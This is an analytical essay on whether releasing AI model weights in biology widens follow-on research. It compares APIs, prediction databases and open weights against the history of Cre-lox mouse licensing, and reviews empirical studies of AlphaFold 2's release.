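Fine-tuning takes more memory because the computer must also keep track of how to adjust each weight. Retraining every weight with a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 640 GB for Evo 2's largest version. That would fill the memory of eight H100s, leaving no room for the training data. Other methods train only a small set of added weights and need much less memory. Developers can also release smaller versions of a model, such as Evo 2's 7-billion-weight version, which takes up about 14 GB and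 fits on one chip.

Computing power is unevenly distributed. NTIA noted in 2024 that leading universities had hundreds of H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of that year. So although open weights give everyone the same file, the groups with the most computers and engineers can do the most with it.

Laboratory capacity also limits research. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 mutations in an afternoon and a group wants to study ten of them in mice. By The Jackson Laboratory's figures, ten colonies could cost from a few tens of thousands of dollars to more than $100,000 a year. A better model may help the group choose the right ten, but the group would still have to pay for the colonies.

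A forecast of the effect of open weights based on the mouse studies should account for the resources users already have. Many of the scientists who took up Cre-lox mice after 1998 probably worked at institutions that already had mouse facilities, so the licence and the supply of animals were the main obstacles. Many biologists who would like to use a large AI model have neither the chips nor an engineer. Changing the licence may do little for them until someone also provides computing power or technical help.

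### Why a database can reach more people than weights

A developer can run a model in advance and publish the results. The AlphaFold database, which Google DeepMind built with the European Bioinformatics Institute, contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist can look up a protein in a web browser without installing anything or knowing how the model works.

If each prediction took one minute on one GPU, predicting 200 million structures would take about 3.3 million GPU-hours and cost about $10 million at $3 an hour. Once the predictions are published, serving another user costs almost nothing. If only the weights are released, every group has to set up the model, and groups interested in the same protein repeat the same calculation.

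A database only covers questions that someone anticipated. A protein with 300 building blocks, each of which could change to any of 19 others, has 300 × 19 = 5,700 versions with a single change, few enough to calculate in advance. It has about 16 million versions with two changes and about 31 billion with three. Anyone who wants to design a new protein will soon need a version that no database contains.

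Databases therefore tend to widen access among biologists who want to look something up, while weights are more useful to people who want to explore new designs or change the model. Public weights can also lead to more databases, because a university or charity can run the model on a group of organisms that the developer ignored and publish the results.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A release is irrevocable if the person who made it can't later stop others from using what they received. A repository can stop shipping a mouse, and a licence can expire, but other laboratories will still have the mice they already received. Similarly, a developer can take down a download page or withdraw a licence, but people who have the weights can still run them and pass them on.

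Open release also prevents the developer from adding protections later. Carter and Butchello point out that people with the full model can remove built-in safeguards, such as a system that screens requests. Withholding the weights helps less if the code and training data are public, because a skilled group with enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer is in much the same position as a scientist with the only tube of a cell line. Cohen and Walsh explain that such a scientist can exclude others by ignoring their requests. Excluding others is harder for a patent owner, who must find out who is using the invention and then threaten or sue them. Releasing the weights puts the developer in the patent owner's position, because the licence may still forbid certain uses but the developer has to discover them.

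Mice can be hard to recall too. In the 1990s commercial repositories could not keep up with demand for engineered mice, and scientists began sending the animals directly to one another, often without checking their genes or testing them for disease (Agca, Amos-Landgraf and colleagues, 2024, *The mutant mouse resource and research center (MMRRC) consortium*). If DuPont had tried to recall every unlicensed Cre-lox mouse in 1997, it would have had no complete list of who had them, and a laboratory could have kept its mice by saying nothing.

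Freezing makes a recall even harder, because a strain that has disappeared from every mouse room can be revived from frozen sperm years later. The Jackson Laboratory needs only two males to preserve a strain this way. Taconic Biosciences (2025) charges academic and government researchers $1,095 to freeze a strain's sperm and $330 a year for storage.

So mice that have spread informally are also partly irrevocable, though much less so than model weights. Someone has to keep paying for a colony or a freezer, and live mice need staff, cages and a courier, all of which leave records an investigator could follow. Each new laboratory needs a willing donor and usually weeks or months to establish its own colony. If nobody maintains the strain carefully, it changes or dies out. An 80 GB file of weights fits on a few dollars' worth of disk space, and one anonymous upload can supply thousands of strangers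 within a day. A newer model may make the file less useful by comparison, but the copies keep all their original abilities.

Google DeepMind shares AlphaFold 3's weights only on request, an approach that falls between these cases. The identifier in each file may help trace a leak, but the company can't delete copies that others have made.

A developer can start with an API and release the weights later, but can't withdraw the weights once they are released. So if nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, there is a reason to wait. Waiting also delays research that needs the weights, and Williams's results for Celera's genes suggest that the delay can reduce such research even after the weights are released.

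## What researchers can do through a service and what needs the weights

In the mouse studies, researchers could use the mice only if they had them. An API lets researchers use a model without having it, because the provider runs it and returns only the results. The agreements with DuPont gave scientists both use and possession, so we can't tell how much of the rise in research that followed came from being able to keep, breed and alter the mice. For a model that already has an API, open weights would mostly add the equivalent ability to keep, copy and alter it.

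### Biological services that resemble an API

Biologists already use some tools without owning them. Many universities run core facilities, shared laboratories with expensive equipment such as electron microscopes and DNA sequencers. A researcher sends in a sample, pays a fee and gets data. As with an API, users don't need to own the machine or know how to run it, and they may have to wait their turn. But a core facility usually belongs to the user's own university, which has little reason to restrict what people do with the results. A dissatisfied laboratory can also buy the same microscope from its manufacturer, whereas a model available only through an API has a single supplier.

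Contract testing is closer to an API in that the supplier is an outside business. A drug company can pay a contract research organisation to test a compound in that organisation's mice without ever receiving the animals. The client normally owns the results, but API terms can be more restrictive. EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* for its protein models, for example, allow only non-commercial use of the API and restrict the patenting of outputs for drug development.

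An enclave is a secure computer system for sensitive data, such as health records and genomes. Approved researchers log in, run their own analyses and take away the results, but the data stay on the operator's computers. Researchers have more freedom than with an API because they choose the code and can examine individual records. Carter and Butchello suggest a similar arrangement for higher-risk models, in which users would work with the weights on protected computers that prevent downloads. In principle, users could then inspect or fine-tune a model without taking it away, so developers have options besides an ordinary API and open weights.

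### Predictions and large screens

The table compares a typical API with downloadable weights for six research tasks. A licence can forbid some of these tasks even where they are technically possible.

| Task | Through an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running predictions | Yes, within the provider's limits | Yes, with suitable hardware and skills |
| Large screening jobs | Up to a quota, unless the provider publishes the results in advance | As many as the user's computers can handle |
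| Exact replication later | Only while the provider keeps the same version running | Yes, with a saved copy and the same settings |
| Inspecting internal workings | Only by changing inputs and comparing outputs | Yes, though some questions also require the training data |
| Fine-tuning on private data | Only if the provider offers it, usually after the user uploads the data | Yes, and the data can stay in the laboratory |
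| Building a new tool | Tools that work with the model's outputs | Also tools that reuse or alter parts of the model |

A service is often the better option for everyday predictions. AlphaFold Server runs AlphaFold 3 for anyone with a Google account and a non-commercial purpose, and users don't have to install anything. According to the European Bioinformatics Institute's guide *AlphaFold Server*, each user can run 30 jobs a day of up to 5,000 tokens each. A token is one building block of a protein, DNA or RNA, or one atom of a smaller molecule. Two proteins of 300 building blocks each, bound to 50 base pairs of DNA, use 700 tokens. A bacterial ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, exceeds the limit because it has more than 10,000 building blocks.

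The server also limits small molecules to a fixed list of common ones, such as chlorophyll. A university chemist who has just designed a possible drug can't use the server to predict how it binds to a protein. Users who run AlphaFold 3 themselves can enter a wider range of molecules, according to Google DeepMind's instructions for the code.

The daily quota matters most for large screens. At 30 jobs a day, a biologist would need about 22 months to screen the roughly 20,000 human proteins for those that attach to one particular protein. The server's terms also forbid users from putting its outputs into docking or screening tools, programs that test how molecules fit together.

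By late January 2026, more than 3,000 scientists had adopted AlphaGenome's API and it was processing about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). But Google DeepMind warns that the API probably won't suit a single analysis of more than a million predictions.

In September 2026 the company ran one very large screen itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes a free academic resource with predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, 9,000 times the API's suggested limit. Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, applied it to the genomes of more than 54,000 people. He grouped rare changes by their predicted effects and found 22% more associations in the DNA outside protein-coding regions, including some that affect protein levels in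 the body.

Publishing predictions in advance, as the AlphaFold database does, removes the need for weights only where many scientists want the same results. Anyone who wants to test many millions of combinations of changes probably still needs the weights and a lot of computing power.

### Repeating a study after a model is retired

A scientist who wants to repeat an old experiment needs the same version of the model that the experiment used. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or had set a retirement date within the next two years. Of the 172 papers that mentioned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after the company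 had withdrawn the model.

GPT-4 was the most common model in the sample, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as 23 October 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice, which may be less time than a journal takes to review and publish a paper. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a reviewer checking one result is unlikely to do so.

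These figures describe general language models. Wolfrath and colleagues left out protein models, and services such as AlphaFold Server may last longer or give users better notice of changes.

A provider could solve much of the problem without releasing the weights. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) propose that providers let users pick an exact version, commit to keeping it available for a reasonable period and assure them that it has not changed. They knew of no provider that did all three. With open weights, researchers don't need these promises because they can save their own copy.

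Researchers can rerun a model later only if somebody has saved its weights. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an attempt to query 15 hosted models again soon after the original experiments. Ten had gone offline in two waves in June and July 2026. One was a version of Gemma 3, which researchers could still download because Google had published its weights. Differences in software, chips or file compression might change the downloaded copy's answers, though.

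Model retirement is also only one obstacle to replication. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) started with 69 software engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to language models. Eight of the studies did not name the model they had used, which releasing weights would not fix.

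### Looking inside a model

Scientists may want to know why a model makes a prediction. An API user can investigate this by changing one letter of DNA at a time and watching how the prediction changes. A stretch of 250 letters has 750 possible single-letter changes, which AlphaGenome's API can easily handle. A user with the weights can also calculate the prediction's sensitivity to every letter in one pass and examine the values the model computes along the way.

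Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model cannot support research on internal mechanisms, and that even open weights are sometimes not enough without the training data or code. They were writing about chatbots and similar services, which may add hidden instructions and filters to the user's request and return only text. A scientific API can be more informative. For example, AlphaGenome's API returns detailed numerical predictions, so the weights add less for someone who only wants to test the model's accuracy.

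The weights did allow a kind of experiment that can't be run through an API that returns only final predictions. *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data*, a post on GenomicsxAI, a blog by genomics researchers, describes one. The researchers left the model's encoder, the part that detects local patterns in DNA, unchanged and trained a small network on its output. The combination accurately predicted how strongly short pieces of fruit fly DNA switch on genes, although AlphaGenome was trained on human and mouse data. This suggests that the encoder had learned patterns that flies share with mammals.

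### Fine-tuning as a cross between two strains

Fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to crossing two strains of mice, because both turn one tool into another. Cre-lox research depends on crossing a strain that makes an enzyme called Cre in a chosen tissue, such as the liver, with a strain that has markers called lox sites on either side of a chosen gene. In offspring that inherit both, Cre cuts the gene out of liver cells and leaves it intact elsewhere. A laboratory that could only order tests on someone else's mice could not make these offspring unless the supplier agreed to breed them.

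Some of the new research after the Cre-lox agreement probably relied on such crosses. Murray and colleagues counted citations, which don't show whether scientists used a mouse as supplied or bred it with another. But if new combinations accounted for part of the variety in later research, an API that rules out fine-tuning would lead to less variety than the mouse results suggest.

The release of AlphaGenome's weights let scientists fine-tune the model on their own data. When the API opened in June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said they would be able to do this once the model was fully released. The weights followed on 28 January 2026. Four weeks later, researchers from several laboratories published a software package for adapting the model to new cell types and experiments, described in GenomicsxAI's *Fine-tuning AlphaGenome in native JAX/Haiku*. A single H100 chip is usually enough if researchers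 train only a small part added to the model. *AlphaGenome Encoder*, a collection of adapted models, includes versions for fruit flies, tobacco leaves and maize cells.

In the encoder experiments, fine-tuning the whole model on one type of laboratory data gave worse results on a separate test of genetic variants than training only the added part. On the same test, averaging AlphaGenome's predictions over a window that matched the laboratory experiment raised its performance by 25%. Anyone with the predictions can do this without the weights. Switching to the adapted encoder added another 10%.

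Having the weights is a clearer advantage when the data are private. A hospital may have patients' DNA sequences that it cannot legally send to an outside company. *BaseCamp* (2026) describes a system that automates the processing of DNA sequencing data, using a fine-tuned language model that runs on local computers. The paper notes that this helps where rules restrict sending sequencing data elsewhere.

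Some APIs permit fine-tuning. OpenAI's customers could upload examples, have the company train a custom version of a model and use that version through the API. But OpenAI closed the service to new organisations in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to train new versions. The versions they already have will stop working when OpenAI retires the underlying models. A mouse supplier would be doing much the same if it bred a custom strain for a laboratory, kept every animal on its own premises and closed the colony when it stopped selling the parent strain.

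Users who have the weights are still bound by the owner's terms. According to Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, any model fine-tuned from AlphaGenome or trained on its predictions must remain non-commercial. These terms resemble DuPont's reach-through claims, but they forbid commercial use instead of demanding a share of the revenue. Companies can use the original model through Google's paid cloud service.

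### Building a new tool

Researchers can build new tools that work with a service's results. AlphaBridge, for instance, takes predictions from AlphaFold Server and shows where the molecules in a structure touch one another. ABCFold would be difficult to build on a web service because it converts one input file into the formats that AlphaFold 3 and two similar models require, runs all three and lines up the results for comparison.

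Other tools reuse part of a model. AlphaGenome normally reads up to a million letters of DNA at once, which is wasteful for a scientist designing pieces 200 letters long. Researchers extracted the model's encoder, which ran about 500 times faster than the full model in their tests, so a laboratory can try many more designs. Outside researchers have also rewritten AlphaGenome in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, to make it easier to modify, as GenomicsxAI's *Porting AlphaGenome to PyTorch* explains.

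For some new tools, the licence for an existing model's outputs matters more than its weights, because a developer can train one model on another's predictions without having the other's weights. The technology company ByteDance trained Protenix, its reproduction of AlphaFold 3, partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold, according to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*. Google DeepMind bans training similar models on AlphaFold 3's outputs, and the terms for AlphaGenome's API include a similar ban. A more permissive licence for outputs would remove this barrier even if the company kept the weights.

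### Counting the models that others have made

Most open models that others adapt are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site and traces family trees from original models to fine-tuned versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models fine-tuned on labelled examples and another 16% to models made by continuing the original training.

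These totals show that people adapt open models on a huge scale, but the totals combine biology models with chatbots, image generators and every other kind of model. They are also a poor measure of new science. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies derived models by a tag that names the parent model. Counting tags misses any model that a laboratory keeps private, and it can include compressed copies that do nothing new.

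The evidence from biology is more like a set of cases. AlphaGenome led to a fine-tuning package, adapted encoders and a rewritten version within about two months of its release. This is good evidence that some biologists wanted to change the model and couldn't do so through the API. It doesn't show how many discoveries will result, or what the same researchers would have done if Google DeepMind had offered fine-tuning as a service.

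### Why scientists' choice of models is weak evidence

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is a much larger study of the language models that scientists use. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model for research or studied one. Some papers compared several families of models, so those that used only one better show what researchers prefer. Open-weight families appeared in 44.0% of these papers in 2026. The share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

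The study measures shares among papers that already use a language model, so it is not evidence that open weights increase research. If 100 scientists switch from GPT to an open-weight model and write as many papers as before, the open-weight share rises without any increase in research.

The growth was also concentrated in Chinese models, which made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for half of all open-weight choices. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, although its weights remained available. If researchers were choosing open-weight models mainly for their openness, Llama's share should have grown too.

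Data on researchers' locations support the same conclusion. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Researchers in China were more likely to use Chinese models but no more likely to use open models from elsewhere. The exact gap is uncertain because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

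Scientists choose a model for its openness, abilities, price, language skills and availability at their institution, and Dunivin could not separate these reasons. Using an open-weight family doesn't mean a researcher downloaded the weights, since several companies sell API access to Qwen and Llama. In the biomedical abstracts that Wolfrath and colleagues studied, 78% of mentions were of commercial models and 12% were of open-weight ones. The two studies cover different periods and count differently, but a commercial service was evidently good enough for many biomedical researchers.

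The mouse study's method would give better evidence about openness. Economists could compare research using AlphaGenome before and after its access terms changed in January 2026 with research over the same period using similar models whose terms did not change.

### What the provider controls

The main argument for an API is that it can reach people who lack the hardware or skills to use the weights. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed pointed to Galaxy, a platform that lets biologists run complex software without managing it themselves. A small laboratory with no programmer may get more use from a free website than from free model weights.

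In return, the provider gains a lot of control. DuPont required licence holders to report on their research once a year, while an API provider can see every query as it arrives. This helps with safety, since an unusual pattern of requests may reveal misuse. But a scientist who enters an unpublished protein sequence may also reveal to the provider what the laboratory is working on. If the provider or a sister company develops drugs, the scientist has to trust the provider's promises of confidentiality.

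Very few universities signed DuPont's licence, but thousands of scientists signed up for AlphaGenome's API in its first seven months, perhaps because an API involves less paperwork. That figure leaves out scientists who stayed away because they worried about secrecy or needed commercial rights. Celera's gene data were also free to academics, yet research on those genes fell behind.

The provider also decides who may use the service and how much. AlphaFold Server allowed ten predictions a day when it opened in May 2024 and 20 by that November, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The limit later rose to 30. Customers had no say in these helpful increases or in OpenAI's unhelpful withdrawal of fine-tuning. A provider can also start charging or turn away whole groups. Google DeepMind turns companies away from AlphaFold Server, and OpenAI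 denies GPT-Rosalind to organisations that fail its checks.

Open weights weaken this control even over people who never download them, because other organisations can set up competing services. The developers of Phenix, a program for working out molecular structures from experiments, run their own AlphaFold server for Phenix users and list more than 166,000 completed jobs. These users don't have to run the model themselves, and if the server closed, another group could open a new one with the same weights.

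## What happened when AlphaFold 2 was released openly

If the findings about mice carry over to AI models, openly releasing a useful model should lead to more follow-on research, more newcomers and more variety. AlphaFold 2 is the best test so far because it was released suddenly, and early enough for the results to reach the scientific literature. In November 2020 the model surprised most of the field by winning a contest for predicting protein structures, with accuracy close to that of experiments. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published the code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. It added 560,000 more that December and expanded the database to over 200 million in July 2022.

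The release could affect two groups of scientists. Structural biologists determine protein structures by experiment, often at a cost of $100,000 or more each. Many other biologists use those structures to study disease, fertility or drugs. AlphaFold 2 could replace structural biologists' experiments as well as assist with them, whereas Cre-lox mice were only a tool for doing experiments. The release therefore might not have led to more follow-on research.

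### Experiments on protein structures

Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, because journals require it. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) counted 61,638 structures deposited there between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. The rate of deposits stayed almost the same after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, and leading journals kept publishing the structures about as often as before. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

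AlphaFold 2 changed how structural biologists worked. Most of them use X-ray crystallography, in which they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the pattern the rays make. That calculation is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before the release, scientists used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar protein of known structure than for other proteins. By the end of the period, the gap was under 10 points. Among scientists who used the shortcut for proteins with no such match and named their starting structure, more than half had taken it from AlphaFold.

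Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins with one another instead of counting the total. AlphaFold 2 gives a confidence score for each building block of a protein. They measured each protein's coverage, the share of it that the model predicts with good confidence, which averaged 87%. They then tested whether experiments increased more on proteins with higher coverage, using 530,495 proteins and 93,522 deposits from 2017 to 2025.

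After 2021, deposits rose by 41% for a fully covered protein relative to one with no coverage. Follow-up deposits, which add another structure for a protein that already has one, rose by 64%. Few proteins have no coverage, so comparing the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage is more realistic. On that comparison, deposits rose by 14% and follow-up deposits by 21%.

These results are compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total. Suppose scientists deposit 100 structures a year of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones. If they shift their efforts and deposit 117 and 83, the total is still 200, but the well-predicted proteins now have 41% more deposits than the others. The study's 41% is also a difference between proteins, not a 41% increase in the field's output. It also depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw counts, deposits grew most for proteins with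 low coverage, which Mohnen and Gans attribute partly to advances in electron microscopy unrelated to AlphaFold.

First deposits, which give a protein its first experimental structure, did not rise. Mohnen and Gans estimate that full coverage lowered their rate by 31%, from only about 0.2% of unsolved proteins a year. But when they repeated the test as if AlphaFold 2 had come out in 2016, they again found a significant fall, so part of the decline began before the model existed.

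A third comparison is between scientists who use AlphaFold 2 and those who don't. For *AI in Science* (2025), a report from the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers and laboratories on location, field, and earlier publications and citations. They then tracked each one's output before and after its first citation of AlphaFold 2 or of work that built on it. Relative to other structural biologists, researchers who adopted the model deposited 45% more structures, and laboratories 27% more. Researchers published only about 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5% more.

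Scientists who adopt new tools may be more ambitious or better funded, and the matched laboratories still differed in their earlier deposits and patents. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also looked at scientists who took up other prominent new methods in structural biology. Most of those groups showed little or no increase in deposits, which suggests that a general interest in new methods does not explain the result. But a researcher may cite AlphaFold 2 because a big structural project is already under way, and matching on past work can't rule that out. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Lab kept full control of the methods and report, according to Ampudia and Richardson's web page for *AI in Science*.

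### Research that uses the structures

The evidence of an increase is clearer for biologists who use structures than for those who determine them. Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it. Their comparison group was the proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2, about 8% of the total, because a prediction added little to what scientists knew about these proteins but a great deal to what they knew about the rest. They excluded papers whose purpose was to determine a structure.

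Research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the increase was 35% to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. However, the solved proteins started with at least nine times as many papers each, so the comparison assumes that research on both groups would have grown by the same percentage without the release.

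By 2024, papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on the solved ones, which supports the view that the model caused the shift. The citation rate was low in both groups, at about 2% of papers overall, perhaps because many scientists look up a prediction without citing it. Some of the relative increase may come from scientists who moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones, so the increase doesn't show how much total research grew.

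Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar shift in 248,191 papers that probably relied on structural information. The share of this work on genes with no experimental structure fell until 2021 and then recovered. By 2025 it was about 5 percentage points higher than the trend in other papers on genes would predict. Attention to previously neglected human genes also recovered. Since the two studies use different papers and comparison groups, their agreement is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 widened this kind of research.

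Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether a potential drug sticks to a protein, and tests on the newly predicted proteins did not rise significantly relative to tests on the others. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. A structure may also be of little use to drug developers until someone shows what the protein does in a disease. Hill and Stein did find more basic research linking these proteins to disease, so drug research may follow.

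### Newcomers and less prominent universities

Mohnen and Gans found that more laboratories worked on each well-predicted protein after the release. Follow-up deposits rose by 58% among laboratories new to a protein and by 138% among those that had already worked on it. In the mouse study, the increase was larger among newcomers. One possible reason for the larger rise among established laboratories here is that they already have the purified protein and the experience that an experiment needs, which a prediction does not supply.

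Companies' follow-up deposits also rose, by 248% compared with 72% for academic laboratories, although the difference is only weakly significant and companies made just 5% of all deposits. This result helps fill a gap left by the mouse study, but it measures the effect of a new model rather than a change in access terms.

Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, examined whether less prominent universities increased their share of published articles. They divided 500 universities into four groups, each producing a quarter of the articles in 17 top journals from 2013 to 2018. The lowest group, which contained 364 universities, increased its share of structural biology articles from about 24% to nearly 29% in the two years after the original AlphaFold won the prediction contest in 2018, and to 30% by 2023.

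Most of that rise came before anyone could download AlphaFold 2, so the open release can't explain it. The timing fits better in other protein research, where the lowest group's share was steady until AlphaFold 2 appeared and then rose from 26% to 30% in two years. Articles on unrelated subjects in the same journals showed no similar change. But the main statistical estimates count every year from 2019 onwards as after AlphaFold, so they combine the period after the open release with the two years before it.

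Evidence on individual scientists is also mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson cite a 2024 version of a study by Yu, in which AlphaFold 2 narrowed the citation gap between more and less cited structural biologists. In the 2026 version, according to Hill and Stein, the gap widened. Evidence on single proteins gives some support to the prediction about newcomers, but it is too early to say that AlphaFold 2 made the field more equal.

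### Why the findings on novelty differ

These studies differ mainly on whether AlphaFold 2 made experiments more varied. Sun and colleagues analysed 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank. They grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70% identical and called a target novel if nobody had deposited a structure from its group before the previous year. The share of novel targets had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after the release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

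Mohnen and Gans concluded that experiments moved closer to existing knowledge. For fully covered proteins, deposits showing a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, and those showing one attached to a biologically relevant molecule, such as a drug, rose by 22%. Deposits that introduced a new group of related proteins fell by 49%, and those that revealed a new type of fold fell by 62%.

| Study | Comparison | What counts as new | Result |
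|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Projects after the release, against the earlier trend | First structure in a group of similar proteins | Decline halted; 4.4 points above trend |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with high and low coverage | A type of fold not seen before | 62% fewer |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Users of AlphaFold 2 and other structural biologists | A structure unlike any earlier one | Odds 53% higher for researchers |
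| Hill and Stein | Papers on unsolved and solved proteins | No experimental structure before the release | 16–25% more papers |

The two studies disagree partly because they define novelty differently. If a protein's closest solved relative shares 60% of its sequence, Sun and colleagues would count its first structure as novel because 60% is below their 70% threshold. Mohnen and Gans would place the same protein about 0.4 from existing knowledge, on a scale where the average protein is at 0.94. They found that better coverage made first deposits more likely for proteins closer than about 1.0 and less likely for those farther away. An increase in projects on proteins like the one with a 60% match would therefore count as exploration in the first study and as a move towards existing knowledge in the second.

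The choice of comparison group also affects what each study can detect. Mohnen and Gans adjust for anything that affects all proteins in a given year, so they would miss a general rise in scientists' willingness to try something new. Sun and colleagues would detect such a rise, but they might also credit AlphaFold 2 with a change that had another cause. They acknowledge that they can't fully exclude the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic or the arrival of other AI models for proteins. However, they found no change of trend among papers that did not cite AlphaFold, which is evidence against such explanations.

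Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compare individual scientists, and this comparison can give a third answer. If adventurous scientists adopt a new model first, its users will produce more unusual structures than other scientists, even if the model doesn't make anyone more adventurous. Following the same scientists over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

These differences do not fully reconcile the two studies. Sun and colleagues found that the decline in novelty halted mainly among proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently, while Mohnen and Gans found fewer first deposits for such proteins than for others. A researcher could narrow the disagreement by applying both definitions of novelty to the same deposits and comparison groups. Until then, the evidence for more variety is fairly strong for biologists who use structures but unsettled for those who determine them.

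### The effect of the model and the effect of openness

Even if all these studies agreed, they would not show what openness contributed. Outside scientists could not use AlphaFold 2 on any terms before July 2021, so the studies estimate the combined effect of the new tool and its openness. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, studied a change in the terms of access to the same mice.

Let Y stand for the amount of follow-on research under each arrangement:

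Y(open) − Y(no model) = [Y(restricted) − Y(no model)] + [Y(open) − Y(restricted)]

The AlphaFold studies are attempts to estimate the left side, which is the combined effect of the model and its openness. On the right, the first bracket is the effect the model would have had under restrictive terms, and the second is what openness added. The mouse study estimates the equivalent of the second bracket. A company choosing access terms for a finished model also needs to know what openness would add.

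Suppose scientists wrote 120 papers on a subject with AlphaFold 2 and would have written 100 without it. Open release added only two papers if they would have written 118 with a restricted version, but 17 if they would have written 103. The studies would report a 20% increase in both cases.

The combined effect of AlphaFold 2 and its open release is a rough upper limit on the effect of openness alone, as long as a restricted release would have increased research at least somewhat. The limit doesn't hold if a restricted release would have reduced research, for example by discouraging other groups from building their own models.

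Google DeepMind's open release of AlphaFold 2 included the code, the weights and a free database of predictions. Hill and Stein's results for other biologists depend on scientists having a predicted structure, which they could look up in the database. If the company had published the same database but withheld the weights, someone studying one human protein might not have noticed a difference. The results therefore support free access to predictions more directly than they support open weights.

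The code and weights did enable other work. For instance, outside developers built ColabFold, which lets scientists run predictions without powerful hardware of their own. They could use it for proteins not yet in the database or for new combinations of proteins. None of the studies separates research that needed the weights from research that needed only a published prediction.

The comparison with other new methods doesn't solve this problem either. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson chose those methods for their subject, their prominence and how other papers cited them, without regard to their access terms. AlphaFold 2 may have outperformed them because it was more accurate, easier to use, better known or more open.

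Research on language models has a similar gap. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) note that people widely agree that open models benefit research, but there is little empirical evidence of how. They identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. These publications show what scientists do with weights, but not how much they would have achieved through an API.

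### Studies that could isolate openness

To isolate the effect of openness, a study needs a model whose access terms change while the model stays the same, and a similar model whose terms don't change. Such cases are hard to find because developers often change the terms when they release a new version. For example, the software analyst firm RedMonk (2026) notes that OpenAI went from the open GPT-2 to the closed GPT-3 and later released the open gpt-oss. If research with GPT-3 differed from research with GPT-2, the cause could be the new terms or GPT-3's much greater capability.

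One comparison by Hill and Stein comes closer. The AlphaFold database left out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so they compared unsolved proteins on either side of that limit, from 10 to 50 amino acids long. Research on the proteins with a published prediction rose about 14-fold relative to the others. But the estimate is extremely imprecise. For 2024 alone, the plausible range is from about double to 200 times as much research.

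This test compares proteins that have a prediction in the database with proteins that don't, under the same model licence. Anyone could still download the code, so at best the test measures the value of having a prediction ready to use. It can't show whether scientists needed the weights. Very short proteins are also unusual, and many have no stable shape to predict, so the result may not apply to ordinary proteins.

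Economists could also use the database's staged release, comparing proteins whose predictions arrived in July 2021 with similar ones added in July 2022, much as Williams compared genes that became public in 2002 and 2003. But Google DeepMind chose the early proteins for their biological importance, so a fair comparison would need pairs of proteins that had attracted equal interest beforehand. Like the length test, it would measure the effect of access to predictions, not to weights.

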